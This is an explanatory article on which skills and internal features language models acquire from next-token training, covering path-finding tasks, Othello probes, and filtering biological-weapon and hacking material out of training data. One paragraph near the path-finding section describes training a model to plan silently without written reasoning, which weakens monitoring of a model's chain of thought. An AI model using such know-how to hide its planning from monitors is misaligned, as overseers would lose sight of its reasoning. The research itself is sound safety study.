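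- In the modular-addition task, the third word was the one whose value equalled the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum reached 100.

Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the models trained on half of them. To get the other half right, a model had to work out the hidden values, since memorising the training pairs wouldn't help. The frequency of examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

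Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did. For modular addition, only the larger models went on to solve the held-out pairs, and only when they had seen the task often.

The loss curves for the comparison task help to distinguish models that learn the task slowly from models that fail to learn it. When the task appeared between ten and a hundred times per batch, models of every size had about the same loss on the task at a given loss on ordinary text. Larger models only improved faster. At one example per batch, the smaller models departed from this pattern one after another as their task loss levelled off, while the larger models kept improving.

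The spacing of examples mattered here too. Supplying 100 examples every 100 batches gave a worse result than supplying one in every batch, although the total was the same. The researchers also measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text matched the direction that would improve the comparison task, in the neurons most involved in that task. The two were almost unrelated in the billion-parameter model, but in the 20-million-parameter model they overlapped erratically from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing the weights that the task needed.

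This is good evidence that common and rare skills compete in real language models, at least small ones. The small OLMo models might eventually have succeeded with longer training, because their runs lasted only about 50,000 steps, and the million-step test used the artificial mixture instead. Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained for unusually long on their data, and they present their explanation as one of several that may all be partly right. If it applies to the much larger models in use today, the skills those models fail to learn would presumably be rarer ones. It also suggests that including more examples of the missing task could fix the problem more cheaply than using a bigger model.

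The previous section's calculation about rare skills does not show which of them a model acquires. On this account, that depends on what else is in the training data.

### A path-finding task that training gets wrong

The path-finding failure has a different cause. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan designed the task for *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* to be as simple as possible while still requiring a model to look ahead.

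The model receives a map shaped like a star, with several arms leading out from a central point. Suppose that the centre is 7 and the arms are

7 → 12 → 4 → 31 → 8
7 → 25 → 9 → 16 → 40.

The prompt lists the eight links in random order, followed by the start (7) and the goal (40). The correct answer is 7, 25, 9, 16, 40. The only choice is whether to go from 7 to 12 or to 25, and it is easy to make by working backwards from the goal. The link to 40 comes from 16, the link to 16 from 9, and the link to 9 from 25.

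Standard training discourages the model from learning this. During training, the model predicts each token from all the correct earlier tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing. To predict 9, it is given the previous token, 25, so it only has to find the link that starts with 25. It can predict 16 and 40 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues.

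The trick is easy to learn, and once the model has learned it, the later tokens provide no further training signal. Only the first step can still train the model to trace the path backwards. That signal is all or nothing, because a backward trace with one wrong link usually ends at the wrong place. If there are ten candidate operations for each of four links, the model has to find the one correct combination among 10,000. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the path. Bachmann and Nagarajan note an exception. If the model already tends to use the same operation at every link, it has only ten options to try.

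They trained three kinds of model on 200,000 maps each: a small transformer, GPT-2 Large (already trained on ordinary text) and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On new maps, all three did about as well as picking an arm at random. The researchers also confirmed that the models were using the trick. Given a randomly chosen first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was maps with 20 arms, which the models struggled to fit even in training.

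Two changes to the training made a large difference. The first reversed the answer, so that it ran from the goal to the start and no step required a choice. The second, called teacherless training, hid the earlier answer tokens by replacing them with a dummy symbol, which made the trick impossible. The table shows the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large got completely right on maps with five points per path, counting the start.

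| Training | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms | 20 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Standard | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Teacherless | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Answer reversed | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

Teacherless training was less reliable than these figures suggest. It failed completely on two-armed maps with paths of 20 points, and it worked for the models trained from scratch only on the simplest maps, if at all. Where it worked, GPT-2 Large learned the end of the path before the earlier points, which suggests that the model had discovered the backward method without being shown it.

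The original experiment is questionable evidence against the "all" claim because learning to plan would hardly have changed the training loss. The researchers trained the models until they fitted the training maps perfectly, which the models could do only by memorising the first steps. The training loss was therefore already close to zero, although learning to plan would have lowered the loss on new maps.

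*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) removed this problem by generating new maps throughout training, 100 million in all, so that memorising them was no use. Small transformers still failed on maps of just nine points. A model that guesses between two arms loses one bit at the first step of every example. Planning would have eliminated that loss, but training did not produce the skill.

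### The shortcut or the missing feedback

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame next-token training and suspect that the problem extends to harder tasks such as writing stories. A novelist has to decide how a conflict will be resolved before describing the conflict. During training, a model can predict the resolution from the earlier chapters, so it may never learn to plan the opening around the resolution. They did not test this on stories. Later experiments on the star-shaped maps suggest that the shortcut is only part of the explanation.

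Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict the token after next as well as the next one. They used the extra prediction only in training, and the models still wrote their answers one token at a time. On two-armed maps, this raised accuracy to 100% with half a million training examples, whereas next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they added. They then replaced these maps with a tree that branches at every point, so that looking up the next link no longer gives the answer. Next-token training began to work and improved with more data and larger models, as expected if the shortcut was part of the problem. But predicting two or more tokens still did better in most settings.

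Their proof, for a simplified two-layer transformer and a tiny map, offers a reason. Under next-token training, the training signals for the two layers depend on each other, so neither layer can improve much until the other has. The extra prediction gives the first layer a separate task, finding the goal. The second layer can then look for the point that leads to it.

Frydenlund disputes that the task shows a flaw in next-token training. He kept teacher forcing and made the task learnable, at least on small maps, with any of several minor changes. For example, he sometimes chose a goal partway along an arm, or mixed arms of different lengths. Both changes leave the shortcut available but add easier versions of the problem, in which the model has to trace back only one or two links. The model therefore gets feedback on parts of the method before it has to carry out the whole. None of his changes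 kept working as the maps grew, and he does not claim to have found a good way to teach search.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) removed the shortcut by asking models only for the first step of the path, which left no later tokens to predict. Each model trained on paths of a single length. A small transformer trained from scratch could find a method for paths of three steps but not four, and making it larger did not help. This agrees with the original experiments, where the shortest paths had four steps. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B managed five steps but not six. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached seven with examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These limits are generous because a model passed if it did detectably better than chance for any number of arms.

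These experiments suggest that missing feedback is the main cause. Frydenlund found that models can learn the task even when the shortcut is available, and Xu and colleagues found that they can fail when there is no shortcut. In both cases, the outcome depended on whether training rewarded part of the method before the model had learned all of it. The shortcut hinders learning in the original task because the model uses it to predict the tokens that might otherwise have provided that reward.

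This also fits the argument in *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) that once a model has perfected the shortcut, the rest of the task is at least as hard to learn as parity. Parity is the task of deciding whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so a method that is nearly right does no better than guessing.

Xu and colleagues also found that models could carry out a method they could not discover. Language models trained directly on paths of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. But models trained on shorter paths, which they could learn, did better than chance on these longer ones. Models taught to write out the backward trace before answering learned to solve 20-step paths in 20 training updates.

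### What other training might produce

In both kinds of failure, the architecture is capable of the task, but the model doesn't learn it. GPT-2 Large failed at path-finding when the answer was written forwards but succeeded when it was written backwards. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, models of the same size learned or missed the same task depending on how often it appeared in the training data.

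Researchers have since found many other changes that make path-finding learnable, and they affect different parts of the set-up:

- Some change what the model predicts. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports reliable success with an objective that hides tokens anywhere in the sequence, so the model can't always work from left to right. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) has the model predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, and reports close to 100% on every map tested.
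- Others change only the data. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts a point from later in the path into the training text as a subgoal. This allowed models to solve longer paths, in some cases with subgoals that they had generated themselves.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves a result of the second kind for a harder problem, searching maps that can contain loops and dead ends. If the training data spell out each move of the search, including the retreats from dead ends, a two-layer transformer learns the method by gradient descent and can apply it to new maps. The proof uses a simplified transformer, an idealised form of gradient descent and carefully balanced data. It does not show that ordinary text contains suitable steps.

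A later stage of training can also teach a skill that an earlier stage did not. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models to compute parity, using data in which only a small share of the examples showed the working. After about 10 million training examples, next-token prediction alone had not produced a model that could solve new ones. When the researchers switched to reinforcement learning late enough in the run, accuracy rose quickly, and the extra examples were a tiny fraction of the total.

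A chatbot may have a skill that next-token training failed to produce in a small transformer. Post-training could explain the difference, but the chatbot may also have been trained with a different loss from the start. Huang, Zhou and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model when it appeared in 2024, already used multi-token prediction.

It is less clear how many skills models fail to learn from ordinary text for the same reason they fail on the star-shaped maps. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the task as a textbook adversarial example for next-token learning, and a task built to cause a failure gives little evidence of how often that failure occurs. Natural text usually mixes easy and hard versions of a problem, which made the task learnable for Frydenlund. But text also leaves out much of the thinking behind it,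 and no one has measured how often the missing steps would have been needed.

Some developers hope to catch harmful plans by reading a model's written reasoning, which works best if the model can't plan far ahead without writing anything down. Xu and colleagues see their results as support for this approach. But they also taught their small transformer to write out its steps, then gradually removed the steps from the training data. Afterwards it could silently plan six steps ahead on two-armed maps, twice as far as it had learned to by itself. Anyone relying on a limit to silent planning would therefore need to know that no stage of training had taught the model to overcome it.

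## Features inside models that the next prediction does not need

The claim that models learn only what reduces training loss is harder to test than the claim that they learn everything that reduces it, because a feature that does not help predict the next token may not affect the output. Researchers therefore look for such features in a model's internal activations. They have found some in models trained on board games, children's stories and ordinary text, and have begun to work out which part of the training signal produced them.

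### What a probe can show

Much of this work uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves in *Emergent World Representations*. The training data listed only the squares played, without the board or the rules, and the model learned to predict the next square. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time.

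Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe, a small neural network, got 1.7% of squares wrong. The model may keep track of the board, but there are two other possible explanations for such a low error rate.

One possibility is that the probe itself computed the board. The moves determine the board, so a probe might do this using activations that merely record the moves, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions. To check, Li and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on a network whose weights were still random. Its error rate was about 26%, against 47% for always answering "empty", because even a random network preserves some information about its input. Training clearly added a great deal to that information. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that researchers later found that a linear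 probe also recovers the board if it sorts the discs into "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it could hardly work out the board from a list of moves.

The other explanation is that the information is present but the model does not use it. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the illegal moves it favoured and the legal ones it missed. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions judged against the same edited board. The model therefore does use its information about the board. But the test can't show whether the model uses a particular disc if changing that disc would leave the legal moves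 the same, because the right prediction is then the same before and after the edit.

A model can also use information inconsistently. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A linear probe recovered the current intersection 91% of the time. Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination can continue with the same turns, but the model scored only 0.10 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated such routes alike. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other valid ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

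### When a feature is useless for the next token

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Mark Rofin, Jalal Naghiyev and Michael Hahn call a feature useless for the next token if a predictor can reach the lowest possible loss on that token without computing the feature.

Whether a feature is useful for the next prediction depends on the position. In Othello, the colour of a corner disc may have no effect on the next move but determine which moves are legal three turns later. Rofin and colleagues test whether a square is useful by flipping its disc and checking whether the set of legal moves changes.

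This test counts some squares as useless even though they matter in combination. Suppose a move traps discs in two directions, either of which would make it legal. Flipping a disc in just one line leaves the move legal, so the test may count the discs in both lines as useless, but a predictor needs information about at least one of the lines.

Under the strong version of the "only" claim, everything a model learns helps it predict the very next token, so a trained model would not represent features that are useless for that prediction.

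### Three routes from the loss to a feature

During training, a transformer processes every position in a text with the same weights. Take the activations at one position, i, and one layer, and call them r. The loss can shape r in three ways:

- Direct learning: r contributes to predicting the token right after position i.
- Pre-caching: later positions read r through attention, so r contributes to predicting later tokens.
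- Circuit sharing: the weights that compute r also do the computing at every other position, so changing them to improve predictions elsewhere changes r as well.

To separate these, Rofin and colleagues compute the gradient twice, once normally and once with r frozen, which means that no training signal can pass back through it. Let g(j) be the normal gradient of the loss at position j, and f(j) the gradient with r frozen. Then

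direct = g(i) − f(i)

pre-cached = sum of g(j) − f(j) over all later positions j

shared = sum of f(j) over all positions j.

Positions before i can't depend on r, so freezing r doesn't affect them and g(j) equals f(j). When we add the three parts, the frozen terms cancel and leave the sum of g(j) over all positions. That sum is the whole gradient, so there is no route besides these three.

This supports the weak version of "only", that the loss steers all learning. It does not establish the moderate version, that everything a model learns lowers the loss somewhere. The shared part includes every side effect of a weight change on r, whether or not the resulting feature is useful.

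Rofin and colleagues also measure how much each route contributed to a given feature. They train a model, use a probe to find the feature, and record its values. Then they repeat the training from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. At each step they calculate how far each part of the gradient moves the feature towards its final values, and they sum the results over the run. A positive total means that the route helped to form the feature. It isn't strict proof that the feature itself improved the prediction, because the gradient passing through r depends on everything r contains.

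### Training with a route blocked

Blocking a route is a more direct way to find out what it does. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, introduced myopic training, which blocks pre-caching. Later positions can still read earlier activations, but the loss at later positions no longer affects how the model learns to compute those activations. If the earlier activations still help with later predictions, Wu and colleagues call them "breadcrumbs", features that the model computed for the present prediction and that happen to be useful later.

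One experiment used a task on which a model does worse if it doesn't prepare for later steps. At each step, the model receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, it should output x. If the switch is on, it should output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small two-layer transformer can't easily calculate ten sines at once, so it does better to calculate each one when the number arrives, even though the current output doesn't need it.

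The transformer learned to do this under ordinary training. A linear probe found the sine in its activations, and the probe could not have calculated the sine itself, because sin(10x) has almost no linear relationship with x. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. The ordinary models had losses below 0.1, while the myopic models had losses of about 1 or more.

The models calculated sines in advance even when the switch was on only 1% of the time. Each sine was a feature that was useless for the next prediction, and the chance that none of the next ten steps used it was 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. This refutes the strong claim. But the feature still lowered the average loss, as the moderate claim requires.

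Pre-caching made much less difference in English. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2's smallest architecture from scratch and got a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that was given only the current token. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of context from breadcrumbs alone. When they fine-tuned Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap in loss between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size.

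Preparing for later tokens can make a model worse at predicting the next one. Wu and colleagues estimated this effect by training a second model solely to predict the next token, while letting it read the ordinary model's activations for the earlier text. Its loss was 3.26, only about 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. *LightMTP* (2026) found that training models to make later tokens easier to read from the final layer also worsened next-token predictions beyond some point, at the scale tested.

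Rofin and colleagues added a way to block circuit sharing, by using one set of weights for the first part of a sequence and another for the rest. They tried both blocks on two toy tasks, with ten training runs per condition. In the first task, the model reads ten random tokens and then predicts tokens drawn from whichever had been most frequent. The running count doesn't help with prediction until the tenth token. Probes recovered the count from early positions least reliably when both routes were blocked, and unblocking either one made recovery more reliable.

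In the second task, the model must find which token most often followed the letter A. A natural solution uses two layers. The first marks each token that comes after an A, and the second counts the marked tokens. Ordinary models got 99% of answers right, models without circuit sharing got about the same, and myopic models got 76%. Marking a token does not improve the prediction made at that point, so without pre-caching, training does not push the first layer to learn this step. The path-finding models had a similar problem when training rewarded only the complete method.

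The researchers then trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap is about six times the one Wu and colleagues measured for GPT-2, even though these models were much smaller, so model size can't fully explain the difference between the two results. The training text was also different, and the TinyStories runs lasted only 1,000 steps, so part of the gap may come from myopic models learning more slowly.

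Probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well whether or not pre-caching was blocked. The exception among the features tested was how far through the original story a token came. In the middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than direct learning did.

How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that next-token models trained on path-finding carried information about distant steps, while models in other settings carried information mainly about the next few tokens.

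### The dispute over the Othello board

Researchers disagree about whether the Othello model has learned a real representation of the board or only enough to pick legal moves. Vafa and colleagues point out that picking legal moves is, on its own, weak evidence of a board representation. They imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

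They compare games instead. If two openings lead to the same board, a model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should eventually allow different continuations. The model that Li and colleagues trained on random games did well on both tests. It also kept playing legally when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones.

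A second model from Li and colleagues, trained on championship games, failed all of these tests. This is surprising, because predicting an expert's move should require more of the board than predicting a legal one. When Li and colleagues edited single squares in the championship model, many squares irrelevant to legality affected its predictions. The model probably failed because it had too little data, since it trained on about 112,000 games instead of 20 million. Good players' games may also cover too few of the possible positions.

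A later test was less favourable to models trained on random games as well. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled examples, and checked how it labelled other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that organises games by board should label two different boards independently. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the transformer scored 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves, but only 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves. It tended to treat boards as alike when the correct next prediction was the same, much as the strong claim would suggest.

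But another experiment by Vafa and colleagues suggests that the model keeps more information than it needs to predict the next move. They fine-tuned the same transformer to predict which colour had more discs on the board. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer with no pretraining. Counting the discs requires knowing the colour of every disc, including those that don't affect the legal moves, so the model must have learned something about those discs during pretraining.

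Rofin and colleagues can explain both results. They trained their own Othello model and measured each route's influence separately for useful and useless squares. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, in arbitrary units.

| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
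| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning helped the model represent useful squares and had no clear effect on useless ones. The model learned the useless squares anyway, through circuit sharing and, to a smaller extent, pre-caching. Probes read useful squares more accurately at every layer, and the difference grew in the deeper layers. So the model represents the whole board, but less reliably for squares that the next move doesn't depend on. This would make boards with the same legal moves easy to confuse.

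These figures come from a single training run of a fairly small model, so the intervals don't show how much a second run would differ. To save compute, the researchers measured only the 16 central squares, at every fourth move, and the results varied a lot between positions. The pattern is plausible because it matches what other groups found by different methods, but the exact values may not hold.

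Researchers disagree partly about how much a representation must do to count as a model of the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, and took this as considerably stronger evidence for the hypothesis than earlier work had provided. The result is stronger evidence that the information is there, but accuracy of this kind can't settle whether a model uses the board consistently, because the taxi model also had a high probe score.

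### Immediate and delayed effects in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model to trace its features would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues examined a finished one, Google's Gemma 2, in its version with 2 billion parameters. They took 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time. For each feature, they found passages in which it was strongly active, set it to zero at that token, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The ratio

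Q = total change in the predictions of later tokens / change in the prediction of the next token

is high for a feature that mainly serves later tokens. Under some simplifying assumptions, it approximates the ratio of pre-caching to direct learning near the end of training, but it can't show how the feature first arose.

Q ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700. The features with the highest values mostly concerned computer code, such as class and method definitions. Many of those with the lowest values also concerned code, such as HTML that refers to scripts. Features for ordinary topics, such as poverty or public gatherings, were more often in between. An automatic classifier sorted the features into "formal" and other kinds using descriptions written by another language model, so individual labels may be wrong. Still, the two groups clearly differed in spread.

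The researchers also tested whether high-Q features explain why probes can partly predict tokens several places ahead. They trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and it relied less on high-Q features. This supports Wu and colleagues' breadcrumbs explanation. Much of what looks like planning in a probe's results may come from features that help predict the next token and also happen to help predict later ones.

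### Are any learned features pure by-products?

The strong claim is false, but most of the features that disprove it still lower the total loss. The sines lower it when the switch comes on, and a disc that doesn't matter for the current move may matter for a later one. Only a feature that was useless at every position throughout training would disprove the moderate claim.

Circuit sharing makes it harder to decide which features are by-products. In the first toy task, the running count appeared at early positions mainly because the same weights computed it at later positions, where it lowered the loss. The count was therefore useful if "feature" means a direction in the activations, but a by-product at the early positions if "feature" means the value at a single position. Under the second definition, models are full of by-products, though not very interesting ones.

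In another small example, from Wu and colleagues' sine task, the activations after the last layer still contained the sine of the current number. Nothing uses it there, because later positions can't read that layer and the output step discards the sine. It was left over from the previous layer, where it did have a use.

A more interesting candidate is the reason an Othello move is illegal. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) used linear probes on Li and colleagues' Othello model to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and to identify why a move was illegal: the square was occupied, the move trapped no discs, or only the opponent could make it. The training games contained no illegal moves, and predicting a legal move requires knowing only which moves are legal, so the reason a move is illegal looks useless at every position. But a model that represents the board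 and whose turn it is already has most of what a probe needs to work out the reason. The distinction between reasons may be only a combination of useful features, and Cao and colleagues leave open whether it has any causal role.

Gemma 2 has some weaker candidates. Rofin and colleagues excluded 1,819 of the 16,384 features, about 11%, because deleting them made little difference to any of the predictions they measured. Some of these features may be by-products. Others may matter beyond the few tokens the researchers examined, have duplicates that compensate for their deletion, or be artefacts of the autoencoder.

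To show convincingly that a model learned a feature that did not reduce its loss, researchers would first have to find the feature in repeated training runs from different random weights, but not in an untrained network. They would then save copies of the model throughout training, delete the feature from each copy at every position, and check that the loss never rose on the next token or any later one. Because a duplicate of the feature could hide the damage, they would also have to train the model again while removing the feature at every step, and confirm that it learned just as fast. Finally, they would need a run that removed an unrelated direction instead, to measure how much harm the removal itself does.

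The same test would apply to any circuit a model uses to monitor its own internal states. It is practical for an Othello model, since Rofin and colleagues already repeated entire training runs to measure influence, but they did not remove individual features during training. At the scale of Gemma 2, researchers can delete a feature from the finished model, but testing whether it helped earlier in training would take too much compute.

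## What models learn when the training data is controlled

Checking whether a feature ever lowered the loss can mean repeating whole training runs, so it is often simpler to change the training data. If a model learns only what lowers its training loss, it should lack any skill that would not lower the loss on that data. This differs from rare tasks, which small models failed to learn even though learning them would have lowered the loss. Researchers have tested the prediction by filtering a subject out of the training text and by using only text from before a certain date. They have also run the reverse test, training models on artificial languages that people supposedly cannot learn.

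### Removing a subject from the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would stay ignorant of facts related to biological weapons if it had never read about them. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on all the text. For the most heavily filtered model, the researchers compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject and removed any training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter, more selective stage.

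The standard test of this knowledge is multiple-choice, and always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second version of the test, in which the model scored each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version, but matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

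A low score might mean that the test didn't bring out knowledge the models had, so the researchers tried to bring it out by fine-tuning. They trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. After 10,000 steps, these models still had not caught up with the unfiltered one, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo methods that suppress knowledge a model already has. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid one such method, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. It doesn't show that they would have been hard to teach with more text, since 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of their original training data.

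The filtered models could still use the missing facts when someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each of which a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. They had still learned to read a scientific passage and answer questions about it, a skill that reduced loss on the rest of the training text.

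### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had much less success in removing a skill. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights would be free for anyone to download, and said it had cut cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

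*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a test in which the model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model has three attempts to make the program run code chosen by an attacker. Moonshot noticed that its models got better at this as post-training expanded, although it had not set out to train them to hack. It traced the improvement to security material in the general text of an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

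The uncut version scored 57.2 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and the released model kept 47.7 of those points, or about five sixths. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the material that Moonshot removed. But the released model failed 19% of the tasks, twice the uncut version's 9.5%. When scores are this close to the maximum, a modest drop can reflect a larger loss of skill, which a harder test might reveal.

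The result doesn't contradict the claim that models learn only what lowers their loss, because the training data still contained much of what rewards hacking. The Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which suggests the cuts did not affect the original pretraining. Kimi K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, and Moonshot then trained it much further on programming.

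### Why facts and general skills respond differently

No one can work out the result of a particular virus experiment from general knowledge of biology, so a model has to read about it. Knowing the result lowers the loss only in passages that mention it or depend on it. A filter that removes those passages also removes nearly all the training incentive to learn the result.

Writing an attack on a piece of software involves reading code, predicting what a program will do with unexpected input, and testing and revising an idea. Ordinary debugging rewards all of these. Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be:

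| | Places where it helps | Places the filter removes | Saving at each place | Total saving before | Total saving after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about a virus | 1,000 | 990 | 4 bits | 4,000 bits | 40 bits |
| Tracing how a program uses memory | 10 million | 200,000 | 1 bit | 10 million bits | 9.8 million bits |

The filter removes 99% of the reward for the fact but only 2% of the reward for the skill. A model may still become worse at hacking because it gets less practice combining the parts, which would fit the moderate drop that Moonshot measured.

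Text can also raise a test score without containing the right answers. O'Brien and colleagues wrote false versions of the biology documents, expecting that training on them would make the models less accurate. Fine-tuning the filtered models on these documents often raised their scores instead. The researchers suspect that the false text familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess which answers were plausible.

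The two filtering experiments can't show by themselves that facts are easier to remove than skills, because they differ in too many other ways. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot filtered only later stages of training and tested whether the model could complete a task, not whether it could recall information. The questions with abstracts are better evidence, because the same models lacked the facts but kept the reading skill. A cleaner experiment would filter both a set of facts and a skill from one model's training data from the beginning.

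### Models trained only on old text

Training a model only on text from before a certain date leaves out everything that people discovered or invented later. Several groups have built such models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists some of them, including Ranke-4B (a set of models with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946) and a series with yearly cut-offs from 2011 to 2022. Researchers made the yearly series to test forecasts on models that had not read about the outcomes.

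*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computing. The old text contains no computer programs, so they could test whether the model trained on it could learn to program from a few examples in its prompt.

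Levine and colleagues gave pairs of old-text and modern models of various sizes a set of Python problems, with 100 attempts at each. The old-text models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, although they slowly improved with scale. All their correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message with a shift cipher, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The researchers think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. But the model could have learned about inverses from arithmetic, and copying a pattern with one change helps predict almost any text, so this small success doesn't require a skill that didn't help predict the training data.

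General language skills depended much less on the date of the text. The old-text model performed similarly to its twin on language understanding and arithmetic but did worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) likewise reports that TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model with a 1913 cut-off, is competitive on general benchmarks.

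Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test: training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a newspaper article that draws on reporting in *Nature*, describes a similar attempt. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment with a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But the model usually failed, and its answers often just imitated the wording of old physics texts.

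This failure is weak evidence about what language models can discover in general. Date-limited models are small by current standards, and their training text is poor because it comes from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A model might fail to rediscover relativity because it is too small or because of transcription errors, even if the original text contained everything it needed.

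Success can be misleading too, because later information gets into the training data. The 1930 model had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although the researchers had tried to filter out anachronisms. Possible sources include documents with the wrong date and modern introductions to old books. Post-training is another source, because Levine and colleagues used a modern model to judge the 1930 model's answers. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this training.

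*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests artificial worlds with hidden laws as an alternative that would avoid the leakage. Zhang describes an experiment of this kind by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues. They gave a model many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. It evidently learned to predict the data without finding the one law that had generated all of it.

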